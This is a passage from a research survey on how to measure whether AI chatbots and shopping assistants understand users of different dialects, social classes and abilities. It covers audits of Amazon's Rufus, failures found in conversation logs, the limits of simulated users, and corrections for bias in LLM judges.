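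Sonnet had answered several of the English questions in languages such as Spanish, French and Indonesian. That is poor service to someone who asked in English, but Sonnet was reacting to the instruction about its audience and may have understood the questions. GPT-4o's accuracy hardly changed.

On writing tasks, the models appeared to do better for non-native speakers, but the scoring method may explain this. The scoring compared each response with the model's own response to the original prompt, partly by counting shared words. In the paraphrasing task, non-native speakers kept closer to the original sentence structure, while native speakers reworded freely. Staying close to the researchers' wording would have raised the score.

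The study also can't show much about people who struggle with English, because most participants rated their own English at C1 or C2, the top two of the six levels on the common European scale.

### Requests that people have already made

Donated requests show what people ask when nobody sets them a task. Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2025), in *The AI Gap*, surveyed 1,000 people, nearly all of them native English speakers in Britain and the United States. They asked for each person's last ten requests to a chatbot and collected 6,482. Participants also placed themselves on a ten-step ladder of social status, which the researchers divided into three classes:

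| | Lower | Middle | Upper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of a request, in words | 27.0 | 22.3 | 18.4 |
| Average concreteness, from 1 (abstract) to 5 | 2.66 | 2.63 | 2.57 |
| Requests with a greeting or thanks | 6.3% | 5.1% | 4.3% |

The difference in length between the lower and upper classes was statistically significant. The difference in concreteness was tiny, though the upper class differed significantly from the others. The paper's summary also presents greetings and thanks as a class difference, but that result was not statistically significant.

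Upper- and middle-class participants also more often wanted help with writing, coding and data analysis, while lower-class participants more often brainstormed, chatted or asked about general knowledge. Their needs differed even when they asked about the same subject, such as money. Lower-class participants asked "What is the best way to reduce my debt", while upper-class participants asked "how long should I invest for?"

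A test made of questions of equal length on a few standard topics would leave out these differences. But Bassignana and colleagues did not test whether models understood the requests, so the differences are not evidence of an understanding gap. Longer requests might distract a model, as padding did in the email study, or they might give it useful detail.

The donated requests would not settle this on their own. They come without a statement of what the person wanted, so a scorer would have to guess. The classes also asked about different things, which makes their success rates hard to compare. Some participants may have invented requests to complete the survey.

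Researchers can't avoid these problems by having a model imitate each social class. *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?* (Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that models only partly reproduced class differences in style, and often caricatured them.

### Letting users define success

Researchers can ask the donor of a request whether the model understood it. Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension for this purpose in *MonitrLLM*. After talking to ChatGPT, a user describes the conversation and its purpose, explains how it went, rates it from 1 to 5 and links to the transcript.

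In a two-week pilot, the researchers recruited 26 students at one American university and obtained 194 usable conversations from 25 of them. They counted a conversation as a failure only if the student's comments or rating suggested that it had not met the student's goal. They then used the transcript and the student's comments to classify what had gone wrong:

| Type of failure | Conversations |
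|---|---|
| ChatGPT misinterpreted the request | 15 |
| The student was dissatisfied for an unclear reason | 11 |
| Repeated attempts produced nothing usable | 10 |
| Factual error or invention | 7 |
| Refusal or inability | 1 |
| Missing or inadequate sources | 1 |
| Total | 45 |

Misinterpretation was the most common failure, affecting about 8% of all conversations. One student pasted in a passage for grammatical analysis, and ChatGPT did not recognise it as a quotation.

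The average rating was 4.19 out of 5, so the ratings alone would have hidden many of these problems. One student rated a conversation 4 after sending 16 follow-up messages, and noted that about 10% of what ChatGPT had said was inaccurate. Conversations with follow-up messages failed 30% of the time, compared with 12% for single exchanges. People often write again because the first answer was wrong, so this difference doesn't mean that follow-ups cause failure.

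The pilot didn't compare groups, so it can't show whether ChatGPT misunderstood some students more than others. Students also chose which conversations to submit, so the 23% failure rate applies only to conversations they thought worth reporting. They could leave the purpose blank, and seeing ChatGPT's answers before filling in the form may have changed how they described their original goal.

The students judged their own results, but the researchers designed the form and the failure categories. Ojewale and colleagues recommend that future users of the tool help decide what it measures.

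In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2025) involved a community earlier in the process. Five Indian health organisations suggested topics and described what made an answer good or bad. Fifteen paid contributors then wrote 810 health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam.

When the researchers consulted community organisations about what counts as success, the organisations said that a chatbot should begin by asking for missing details, because people often leave them out. The test couldn't measure this, though it was one of their main requirements, because it allowed only one reply to each question and its four criteria (clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness) did not include asking for clarification.

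*DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) tests how language models treat disabled people. The researchers held workshops with more than 100 disabled people and dropped any proposed category of harm that the disabled contributors did not find meaningful. The project team, which included disability specialists, then wrote most of the prompts.

*DisaBench* measures harm, which may or may not involve misunderstanding. In one of its examples, a blind person asks how to fry an egg, and the model suggests touching the hot pan to check whether the egg is done. The model understands the question but gives dangerous advice. In another, a Deaf person asks about careers, and the model lists jobs that Deaf people can have, which does not answer the question.

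### What researchers' prompts leave out

The questions in Hamna and colleagues' study include several details that a researcher might not think to add. One person wrote that older women at home recommended breastfeeding immediately after birth but hospital doctors prevented it, and asked what to do. A medical exam question might cover breastfeeding but leave out the disagreement between family and doctors.

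People can also have several aims in one request. A woman who had given birth by Caesarean section wrote that everyone was telling her to have another child. She wanted a vaginal birth this time, and asked what difficulties there might be and what precautions to take. A model could answer one question and miss the other, or answer both without recognising the pressure she was under.

Real requests often depend on unstated knowledge too. One user asked a health chatbot which days mothers had their check-ups "under the Magare Karam scheme". The user didn't explain the scheme or say where they lived.

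People also increasingly leave out what they want the model to do. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025 and found a shift of 14.9 percentage points from stating the requested action to leaving the model to infer it. A test that always states the action may therefore miss a growing source of misunderstanding.

Some tests exclude personal requests on purpose. For *Who Gets Left Behind?* (2025), a test of what models know about accessibility, GPT-4.1 drafted 50 questions, and human reviewers discarded 15 that were narrow, redundant or implicitly personal. Excluding personal questions makes sense for testing knowledge of policy, but it leaves out the kind of question a disabled person might ask about their own life.

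Other researchers have written prompts that resemble matched pairs but make different requests. *AccessEval* (2025) pairs 234 neutral questions with 2,106 versions that mention a disability. One question asks how parents can support children's education at home, and its partner asks the same about children with vision impairments. The second question should get a different answer, so a difference between the answers would not show that the model misunderstood.

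Paying community members to write questions fixes only some of these problems. Hamna and colleagues found that real questions from a chatbot's records contained less explicit detail than questions written for the study. The coordinators had asked contributors to include enough context, which may have removed some of the difficulty of real requests. The written questions were also less urgent, and the examples shown to contributors influenced what they wrote. After seeing an example about snakebites, contributors wrote several questions about rat bites.

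### Do the two kinds of test give different results?

A direct test would give the same system both researchers' prompts and a community's own requests, then compare the gaps in understanding found with each. No known study has done this, but two come close.

Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, gave models 396 multiple-choice questions directly, then had people work on the same questions by talking to the models. A model's accuracy when tested directly did not predict how well people did with its help. Real users can therefore change a test's result, but the study's summary reports no comparison between groups of users.

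Seshadri and colleagues compared groups and also tested their customer-service agent with GPT-4o playing the customer. They used the GPT-4o results to choose 18 shopping tasks with success rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%, so the agent's average success rate with the simulated customer was 50%. That average was almost right for speakers of Standard American English, but about 11 points too high for speakers of African American English.

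The close match for SAE speakers is partly luck, because errors on easier and harder tasks cancelled out. On the tasks that the simulated customer never completed, the agent succeeded with American participants 30.8% of the time. Some of that difference is expected, since a task that fails in five trial runs may succeed in a sixth.

The results don't show that the agent misunderstood AAE speakers more often. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations with real people and held the user responsible for 62% of them, the agent for about 24% and both for 11%. They didn't report these figures by dialect.

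One result does fit an understanding gap. The agent took the right action with the wrong details in 39.0% of tasks with AAE speakers, compared with 25.2% for SAE speakers. But this could also be because participants gave it the wrong details. Asking them to confirm what they had meant would have helped separate the two explanations.

### Who contributes, and at what cost

People who contribute to a test may differ from the group they are supposed to represent. The Indian health organisations work with communities that include poor and rural people, but 14 of the 15 people who wrote the questions had studied at university, and all 15 used chatbots regularly. The 100 or so disabled people in the workshops came through an employee network, so people without jobs were probably missing.

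One misunderstood request, even from an unrepresentative volunteer, shows that a system can fail in that way, but estimating how often it fails for a group requires a sample that resembles the group, including people who rarely use chatbots.

Members of a community also disagree with each other. In *DisaBench*, four annotators with experience of disability judged the models' responses, with two judging each response. The two disagreed on 27% of responses, and average kappa was only 0.31. For responses that might express pity, kappa was 0.09, barely better than chance. Among the health organisations, one favoured reassuring answers even if they were slightly optimistic, while another wanted complete facts with references.

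This is a smaller problem for measuring understanding than for measuring harm, because researchers can ask the person who made a request what they wanted. They can then report the community's disagreements about quality separately.

Contributing can also be a burden. The health organisations received no payment, and the students who tested MonitrLLM got only a chance to win one of six $50 gift cards. The *DisaBench* annotators had to read demeaning material about disability, so Kim and colleagues limited their sessions to 60 to 90 minutes.

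Donated conversations may reveal private details about a person's health, finances or family problems. Ojewale and colleagues asked students not to submit sensitive conversations and let them delete anything they had submitted. Such rules protect contributors but also remove some of the conversations in which a misunderstanding could do the most damage.

### Restoring the matched pairs

Each donated request comes in only one version, but other speakers can write a second. Researchers can then compare two wordings of the same request while keeping to subjects people actually ask about.

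Hamna and colleagues also had contributors translate 260 real English questions from a chatbot's records into each of the three Indian languages while preserving the intent. The researchers left these questions out of the evaluation because many came from longer conversations and made little sense alone, such as "Tell me about implants." Others, such as "how to take the shadow pill", required specialist knowledge to translate accurately.

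For future tests, the researchers plan to let contributors add context and even change the intent. This would produce clearer questions, but the two versions would no longer be matched pairs. A study of dialect could avoid these problems by working as follows:

1. AAE speakers donate requests they have sent to a chatbot, together with the earlier messages in the conversation. They remove personal details and write down what they wanted.
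2. People who know both AAE and the subject rewrite the requests in SAE. They keep all the information and leave unsaid whatever the original left unsaid.
3. The donors check that the new version asks for the same thing, and say what would count as success.
4. The researchers give the system both versions, with the same earlier messages.

Rewriting a request may make it clearer, whatever the dialect. If AAE lowers the rate of understanding by 5 percentage points and rewriting raises it by 3, the AAE originals would score 8 points below the SAE rewrites, which would exaggerate the effect of dialect.

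To correct for this, the researchers can also collect requests from SAE speakers and ask AAE speakers to rewrite them. Here the AAE versions benefit from the rewriting, so they would score only 2 points below the SAE originals. Averaging the two differences gives 5 points, the true effect of dialect. This works only if rewriting helps equally in both directions and dialect has the same effect on both sets of requests.

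Even a good set of pairs misses gaps caused by differences in what groups ask about, so researchers should also report how often the system understood each group's original requests. *A Cross Community Agenda for Speech AI* (2026) recommends that every overall score come with at least one evaluation in which the affected community decides what counts as success.

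## Auditing deployed products and real conversations

An interaction audit tests a whole product, because the search system, hidden instructions and filters around the model can each create or close an understanding gap. For example, a search system that matches exact words may fail on a dialect word that the model would have understood.

Testing the model alone can also reveal faults that users never encounter. Khanmigo, Khan Academy's tutoring chatbot, sends numerical problems to a calculator, so a test of the underlying model would count arithmetic errors that students don't see. Harvey and colleagues, who use Khanmigo as an example, add that what counts as good service depends on the product. Withholding the answer is appropriate for a tutor but not for a shopping assistant.

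### The audit of Rufus in five steps

Harvey and colleagues divide an audit into five steps: choosing a target, collecting prompts, perturbing them, collecting responses and evaluating them. They tried this out on Amazon's Rufus.

An outside auditor usually can't send prompts to a product automatically, but can type them by hand or build a copy of the product by giving its hidden instructions to a publicly available model. Harvey and colleagues typed their prompts into Amazon's app. This tested the whole product, including its search of Amazon's catalogue and customer reviews, and let them start each conversation from a particular item's page.

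They took their prompts from questions that Amazon suggested to shoppers or said shoppers were asking, such as "Is this coffee maker easy to clean and maintain?" For questions about a specific product, they picked a product at random from the first page of search results. Unlike the paired tweets that the same researchers criticised, these prompts are requests someone might make of Rufus, and an auditor can check the outcomes. But Amazon chose which questions to publish, and may have left out kinds of questions that Rufus handled badly.

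Harvey and colleagues used Multi-VALUE to rewrite the prompts in African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singapore English, and kept the Standard American English originals. They then made each version less formal in stages, first removing capitals, then removing punctuation, and finally adding typos. The six varieties and four levels of formality gave 24 combinations of 30 prompts each, or 720 prompts in total.

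The rewriting was much heavier for some dialects than for others. Many of the Chicano English prompts were identical to the originals, while some Appalachian prompts changed so much that the researchers discarded them and generated new ones. The audit therefore can't rank the dialects by how well Rufus serves their speakers.

Harvey and colleagues used a new Amazon account, cleared the history after every prompt, and sent each prompt once because repeats consistently gave the same response. They labelled responses by hand as unsure if Rufus asked for clarification or said it lacked some information, and as incorrect if they contained a factual error. For questions about a product, they accepted any answer that pointed to relevant text on the product's page, which comes close to measuring whether Rufus understood the question. Some of the other errors were also clearly misreadings. For example,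 when a typo turned "OLED" into "olde", Rufus described TVs "known for their vintage aesthetic".

Rufus gave unsure responses significantly more often to prompts in Indian and Singapore English than to prompts in SAE, and incorrect responses significantly more often to prompts in those two dialects and in AAE. Misspelled dialect prompts had the highest error rates, and Harvey and colleagues conclude that typos make the dialect problem worse. However, these prompts would also have the highest error rates if typos raised errors by the same amount in every dialect, leaving the gap between dialects unchanged.

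The sharpest result concerns the verb "to be" in questions about a specific product:

| Wording | Prompts | Incorrect responses |
|---|---|---|
| With the verb ("Is this jacket machine washable?") | 108 | 6 (6%) |
| Without it ("This jacket machine washable?") | 36 | 25 (69%) |

In all 25 failures without the verb, Rufus searched for other products instead of answering. The evidence is narrower than that count suggests, because the 36 prompts without the verb are probably nine rewrites of at most six questions. The 144 prompts in the table match six questions in each of the 24 combinations, and each rewrite appears at four levels of formality. Harvey and colleagues describe the questions as otherwise identical, but the pair in their screenshots also differs by the word "here". Deleting only the verb from several dozen standard questions would be an easy way to test whether its absence causes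 the failures.

### What a copy can and can't reproduce

Harvey and colleagues also built a copy of Rufus from GPT-4o mini and instructions that someone had posted online as Rufus's own. They could not confirm that the instructions were genuine. The copy let them run 1,620 prompts automatically. Like Rufus, it gave more unsure responses to prompts in the minoritized dialects.

The two systems agreed on whether to express unsureness for over 90% of the prompts they both received. Agreement that high could arise by chance if unsure responses are rare. Two unrelated systems that each express unsureness on 5% of prompts would agree about 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). The copy also had no access to Amazon's products, so Harvey and colleagues couldn't test it for incorrect answers and could not have used it to find the problem with missing verbs.

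A copy of the product may be more useful for finding causes, because an outside auditor can't change the real product's components. Harvey and colleagues suggest changing one component at a time, such as the instructions, to see how the results change.

### What the audit supports, and whether Rufus has changed

The audit shows that a widely used product had a specific, repeatable fault. Amazon could fix it without knowing how many shoppers it affected, and Harvey and colleagues suggest training Rufus on common grammatical patterns such as the missing verb. However, the 69% failure rate is for certain rewritten questions, not for AAE speakers, who don't drop the verb in every sentence and may drop it less when they type to a shopping assistant. The rate also can't be applied to other products, which may use different models and search systems.

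Rufus has changed a good deal. Amazon describes more than 50 upgrades and a router that chooses among Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, Amazon's own Nova and a custom model for different types of query. The assistant also remembers customers' shopping activity. Amazon replaced Rufus with Alexa for Shopping in May 2026 but kept some of the old technology in use behind the scenes, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Shifts Strategy, Replaces Rufus With Alexa Shopping Agent*. *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the successor had over 400 million users in a year.

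The old failure rate may therefore be too high or too low for today's assistant. A stronger model may understand the question without its verb. But shoppers used to open Rufus by clicking an icon, while the new assistant answers from Amazon's main search bar, as Bloomberg's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026) describes. In a search bar, "this jacket machine washable" looks even more like a search for jackets.

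A new audit would also need a different design. The assistant may use a shopper's history to interpret an unclear message, so an empty account no longer represents a typical customer. The auditor should send each prompt several times, because the new system's responses may be less consistent than Rufus's were.

### Signs of misunderstanding in conversation logs

An audit with prepared prompts can find only the faults that its prompts trigger. Conversation logs, the records of what users typed and how the product replied, cover whatever people asked. But they don't record what people meant, so researchers look for signs in how users react. A shopper who asked about washing a jacket and received links to other jackets might leave any of these signs, all of which have other explanations:

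| Sign | What the shopper might do | Another reason for doing it |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | Ask again, adding "is" | To get a second version of a good answer |
| Correction | Type "no, the one on this page" | To fix a slip in the first message |
| Complaint | Click a thumbs-down button | To express annoyance that the jacket needs dry cleaning |
| Abandonment | Close the app | The answer was all they needed |

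Business measures are even harder to interpret. Amazon reports that customers who use its assistant are over 60% more likely to buy something on that shopping trip. A shopper who asks about one jacket, gets links to others and buys one of those would count towards that figure, even though the assistant misread the question. People who consult the assistant may also already be closer to buying.

Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, looked for such signs in 249,834 conversations with Anthropic's Claude from April and May 2026. They found "friction", meaning anything that slowed a user's progress towards a goal, in 49.7% of conversations. Friction is a far broader category than misunderstanding, because it also includes invented facts and things Claude couldn't do.

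Among conversations with friction, Shao and colleagues attribute the friction to the model in 38.6% and to the user in 19.4%. In the other 42.0%, the user left something out and the model then misinterpreted the request. That pattern would affect about 21% of all conversations, so misinterpretation is common even with a recent model.

It is less certain whether the user or the product was at fault, because a language model applied the labels and could judge a request incomplete when it didn't understand the wording. If it misread "this jacket machine washable?" as Rufus did, it might report that the shopper hadn't said what they wanted. A comparison of groups would then attribute the product's failures to the people it misunderstood.

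Shao and colleagues tested their instructions for each label on ten conversations from a public collection and revised the instructions until the model's labels all matched their own. Perfect agreement on ten conversations used for tuning is weak evidence that the labels are accurate on a quarter of a million others.

Users usually tried to fix the problem. In 49.7% of the conversations with friction (coincidentally the same as the overall friction rate), they supplied missing information or corrected the model, and in 22.3% they reworded the request. The first approach led to clarification, learning or a better result 61.8% of the time. Rewording more often led to none of these. People may reword when they can't tell what went wrong, so the difference doesn't show that correcting the model would have worked better for them.

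Still, a group comparison should count these repairs, because they take effort from the user even when the request eventually succeeds. Shao and colleagues could not see when users left a chat and started again in a new one, so a count of repairs would miss some of the effort.

### Failures that users don't mention

When a model fails, many users don't react in a way that a monitoring system could count. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) examined 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. WildChat gave users free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish their conversations. A newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, judged that 62,557 of the conversations contained a failure. In 79% of these, the user gave no sign of a problem. The failure was visible in 12%, and the rest were mixed.

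Two common types of failure that go unmentioned are relevant to whether the assistant understood the user. In a "silent mismatch", the assistant pursues a different goal from the user's, but the answer is plausible enough that neither side raises the problem. A shopper who receives links to the wrong jackets and browses them anyway might be an example. In a "walkaway", the user stops abruptly without explanation, as a shopper would by closing the app after receiving those links.

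The 79% is high partly because in 63% of the conversations the user sent only one message, so there was no later message in which they could rephrase, correct or complain. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at longer conversations, where users had a chance to object, 50% of failures were still invisible.

These conversations came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the single-message requests to four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also made fewer silent assumptions about what the user wanted, in 10.0% of its responses compared with 15.8% of the original responses.

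Potts and Sudhof add that most of the remaining failures were still invisible. The rerun can't establish that, because no user saw the new responses. It shows that newer models fail less often on the same requests, but not how often users would notice the remaining failures.

Finding silent mismatches also depends on inferring a goal that the user never explained. The labelling models could infer the same wrong goal as the assistant and record a success. This would happen more often for a group whose writing both models often misinterpret, so that group's unnoticed failures could be undercounted the most.

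### Why equal complaint rates can hide a gap

The rate at which people complain about misunderstandings is the product of two others:

complaint rate = share of requests misunderstood × share of misunderstandings reported

Two groups can therefore complain equally often when a system misunderstands one of them twice as often:

| | Requests misunderstood | Misunderstandings reported | Complaints, as a share of all requests |
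|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10% | 60% | 6% |
| Group B | 20% | 30% | 6% |

People in group B may be more polite, expect nobody to act on a complaint, or blame themselves. They may also not notice the misunderstanding. If they reported only 20% of cases, their complaint rate would be 4%, and the group getting worse service would appear to be getting better service.

How often users complain also depends on the subject of the conversation. Potts and Sudhof found that visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users are often experts and can check whether code works. A group that mainly writes code may complain more than a group that mainly asks for stories, even if the system understands both equally well.

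Written complaints are also much rarer than other reactions. In *UXBench Pro*, Hong, Lei and colleagues (2026) built 1,000 test cases from conversations with a widely used Chinese AI assistant. All the conversations came from users who had given explicit negative feedback, yet only 11.5% of the final cases contained a complaint in words. In 39.7%, the user tried to recover, for example by asking again. Counting these attempts as well as complaints would catch more failures, but groups may differ in how readily they try again, as they do in how readily they complain.

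A better remedy is to check conversations that drew no complaint. In the table's example, 94% of each group's requests drew none. Reviewing a random sample of those requests would show that the system had misunderstood about 4% of group A's and 15% of group B's. The reviewers would need to learn what the users had meant, such as by asking them soon afterwards, as MonitrLLM's form does.

### Scripted tests and real users

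Product teams often test a chatbot with exam questions or with another model playing the user, because recruiting people is slow and expensive. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, compared both kinds of test with how well people did when using chatbots. They gave 1,298 adults in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some participants had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

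The models knew enough to help, but the knowledge did not reach the participants' answers:

| | Identified a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model given the full description | 94.9% |
| Model talking to a participant, at any point | 66% to 73% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with chatbots. The groups did not differ significantly in their choice of care. These are older models, so the percentages don't describe current chatbots, but the two large drops show where a test without human users can go wrong.

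Participants often left out information that the model needed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of it. In 7 of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. The model sometimes focused on the wrong part of a message, and in one conversation it expanded on "Saudi Arabia", which was not central to the case. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

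The model's misunderstanding explains only some of this. If a user never mentions a symptom, the model hasn't misread the request, although a good assistant might have asked. The second drop, from the conversation to the final answer, came after the model had already named a relevant condition.

Neither kind of scripted test predicted these results. In several cases a model scored over 80% on exam questions about the relevant conditions, while fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded. When Bean and colleagues had a model play the participants, the simulated users did better than real ones, and their results correlated only weakly with those of real users.

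For group comparisons, the danger is that a simulator may imitate some people better than others. Seshadri and colleagues measured this for the customer-service agent they tested with SAE and AAE speakers. They divided the tasks into six levels of difficulty and averaged the size of the error at each level:

calibration error = Σ (share of tasks at each level × |success rate with people − success rate with simulated users|)

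The error was 11.7 percentage points for SAE speakers and 20.3 for AAE speakers. Among people aged 18 to 34, it was 13.0 for SAE speakers, 15.6 for Kenyans, 17.6 for Nigerians, and 18.9 for both Indians and AAE speakers. The formula ignores whether an error is positive or negative, so chance alone pushes the measured error above zero, especially in small groups. The smaller differences may therefore mean little.

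The simulated customers behaved unlike any of the groups of people. They used polite expressions such as "please" in 39.2% of their messages, compared with 19.9% for people, and asked questions about twice as often. Changing the model that played the customer from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5 raised the same agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%, a change almost as large as the gap between SAE and AAE speakers.

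Simulation also misrepresents what needs fixing. Seshadri and colleagues attributed 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers to the agent alone, about twice the share with real people. A team that relied on simulated customers might therefore focus on the agent's mistakes in carrying out clear instructions and neglect the problems caused by unclear ones.

### Which logs identify groups, and what privacy prevents

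Seshadri and colleagues knew their American participants' race and dialect because they asked. Logs of ordinary use seldom come with such answers, and the sources of real conversations differ in what they offer instead:

| | Group information | How researchers obtained it | Main obstacle to comparing groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Country and language | Labels attached to each conversation | Nobody outside Anthropic could read the conversations |
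| Hong and colleagues | Age, region, education, life stage, type of device | Clues in conversations and device data | A model rewrote the published requests |

Anthropic ran the analysis for Shao and colleagues with Clio, a tool that labels conversations and releases only totals for clusters of similar ones. This protects users' privacy, but it meant the researchers could not check whether a particular case of friction was a misunderstanding. A user's country, like other location data, is also a weak indicator of dialect.

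The totals also limit how the country labels can be used, because Anthropic's tables link only two features at a time, such as country and friction. People in different countries ask for different things, so a fair comparison needs friction rates for each kind of task within each country. That requires a table linking country, task and friction. Shao and colleagues used the country labels to study how people learn with Claude, and did not compare friction between countries.

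Hong and colleagues offer much richer labels, but the labels are inferred. If the system infers someone's schooling from their messages, it may be detecting the same writing style that the comparison is supposed to examine.

Their cleaning also removed evidence about how well models understand requests. They discarded garbled text and failed speech recognition, and used a panel of AI models to exclude conversations whose requests seemed ambiguous or unanswerable. Those steps make sense for building a benchmark of good questions, but a model may label a request ambiguous because it handles the dialect poorly. To protect privacy, they also had a model rewrite the requests to keep the intent and remove identifying details, so the published wording is no longer reliable evidence of how people of a given age or region write.

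Because the set starts from negative feedback, it also leaves out users who never click a button to object, and it includes no matching sample of successful conversations. Researchers therefore can't use it to calculate how often the assistant misunderstands each group, however good the labels are.

A company could avoid some of these losses by comparing groups before it strips the data. It could invite users to state their dialect or first language, have speakers review a random sample of consenting users' original messages, and publish only the counts for each group and kind of task. Small groups would still be difficult, because a count of three or four people can identify someone, and combining groups to protect them could hide the gap.

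## How judges and annotators distort the comparison

In most tests of understanding, a person or a model judges whether a response fits what the user wanted. That judge may understand one group of users less well than another. If a judge mistakes "this here jacket machine washable?" for a product search, as Rufus did, it will see links to other jackets as a good answer and a correct "yes" as a mistake. Such errors can create a gap between groups or hide one.

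### How a judge's errors change the gap

Sensitivity is the share of understood requests that the judge marks as understood. Specificity is the share of misunderstood requests that the judge marks as misunderstood. If p is the true rate of understanding, then:

observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

The first product counts the successes that the judge recognises, and the second counts the misunderstandings that the judge misses. Suppose that a system understands both groups equally well, but the judge more often rejects good responses to group B:

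| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of understanding | 90% | 90% |
| Specificity | 90% | 90% |
| Sensitivity | 95% | 85% |
| Observed rate | 86.5% | 77.5% |

The calculation is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.865 for A and 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.775 for B. This 9-point gap comes entirely from the judge, and scoring more requests would only make it look more certain.

A judge can hide a gap when it misreads requests in the same way as the system. Suppose the system understands 95% of group A's requests and 80% of group B's, and the judge correctly marks 95% of the understood requests in both groups as understood. If the judge catches 90% of the misunderstandings in group A but only 50% in group B, the observed rates of understanding are 90.75% and 86%, so a 15-point gap appears as 4.75 points. This could easily happen when the judge and the system are models that learned from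 similar text.

A judge distorts the comparison less when its error rates are the same for both groups, because equal error rates shrink a true gap but can't create a false one. The measured gap is the true gap multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, so a judge with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity would show a 15-point gap as 12.75 points.

### Correcting the rates with human checks

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect screening tests. It solves the formula above for p:

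corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.865 − 0.1) / 0.85 = 90% for A and (0.775 − 0.1) / 0.75 = 90% for B, so the false gap disappears. To estimate sensitivity and specificity, people check a sample of the judge's verdicts.

These corrections need a separate sample for each group. If a researcher checks only group A and applies its figures to group B, B's corrected rate is 79.4% and the gap between the groups grows to 10.6 points, which is worse than no correction. Averaging the two groups' sensitivities makes the gap 11.3 points.

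Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem when comparing models instead of groups. The denominator of the correction, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, its J was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. Correcting both models' scores with the judge's error rates for only one of them can reverse the comparison, and in biology this gave a confident result in favour of the less accurate model. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values. Reporting the same figures for groups of users would be equally useful.

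The correction costs precision. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance, here with r for the observed rate among n judged requests, and with m₁ and m₀ for the numbers of understood and misunderstood requests in the human-checked sample:

variance = [r(1 − r)/n + p² × sensitivity(1 − sensitivity)/m₁ + (1 − p)² × specificity(1 − specificity)/m₀] / J²

Suppose the judge scores 1,000 requests from each group in the example, and people check a random 200 more from each. About 180 of those 200 will be understood and 20 misunderstood. The gap then has these 95% margins of error:

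| Method | Expected gap | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 9 points | ±3.3 |
| Judge, corrected separately for each group | 0 | ±8.6 |
| The human checks alone | 0 | ±5.9 |
| Human checks, adjusted using the judge | 0 | ±4.7 |

The uncorrected result is precise but wrong. The corrected result is right on average, but its margin of error is too wide to rule out a gap of 8 points. Even if the judge scored unlimited further requests, the margin would only narrow to ±7.5 points. In this case, it would be better to use the human verdicts alone.

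The last row uses PPI++, one of the methods that Fiedler tested. It starts with the human-checked sample and uses the judge to correct for that sample being unusually easy or hard:

adjusted rate = human rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all the other requests − judge's rate on the sample)

The researcher chooses λ to minimize the variance, so a poor judge gets little influence. Lee and colleagues show that PPI++ can be biased when the checked sample has a different mix of requests from the rest, whereas the older correction still works if the judge's error rates depend only on whether a response is right. Both methods treat the human checkers as correct.

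### How well people understand an unfamiliar dialect

The Philadelphia court reporters got 82.9% of words right when they transcribed spoken AAE, but that figure overstates how well they understood the speakers. Jones and colleagues found that only 59.5% of the sentences were transcribed accurately. They also asked the reporters to paraphrase each sentence in "classroom English", and only 33% of the paraphrases were correct. In 31% of sentences, the transcription changed who did something, what they did, or when or where it happened.

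The reporters heard each sentence twice, at high volume, with ten seconds to write. After hearing "He a delivery man", one typed "he's Larry, man" and paraphrased it as "He's a leery man". Reporters sometimes transcribed every word correctly and still got the meaning wrong, so an accurate transcript doesn't show that the transcriber understood the sentence.

Accents are only one reason these figures don't give the error rates of people who judge chatbots. Jones and colleagues chose sentences for their AAE grammar and asked court reporters to paraphrase them, which isn't part of a reporter's job. They also compared the reporters' performance with the certification standard, not with their performance on SAE. *Evidence and Assessing Verbatim Transcription Quality* (Walker, 2026) compared transcription of Black English and SAE by private services. Human transcribers and AI both made more mistakes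 on Black English, and the mistakes often changed or obscured the meaning in ways that would matter legally.

A reader who doesn't know a dialect may also call a clear sentence ambiguous. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Are Philly court reporters accurate with black dialect?* (2019) describes a 2007 appeal in which a dissenting federal judge argued that "he finna shoot me" could refer to the past or the present. The sentence can only mean "he is about to shoot me", since AAE speakers don't drop "was". An annotator who made the same mistake might not mark a chatbot down for misreading a clear request.

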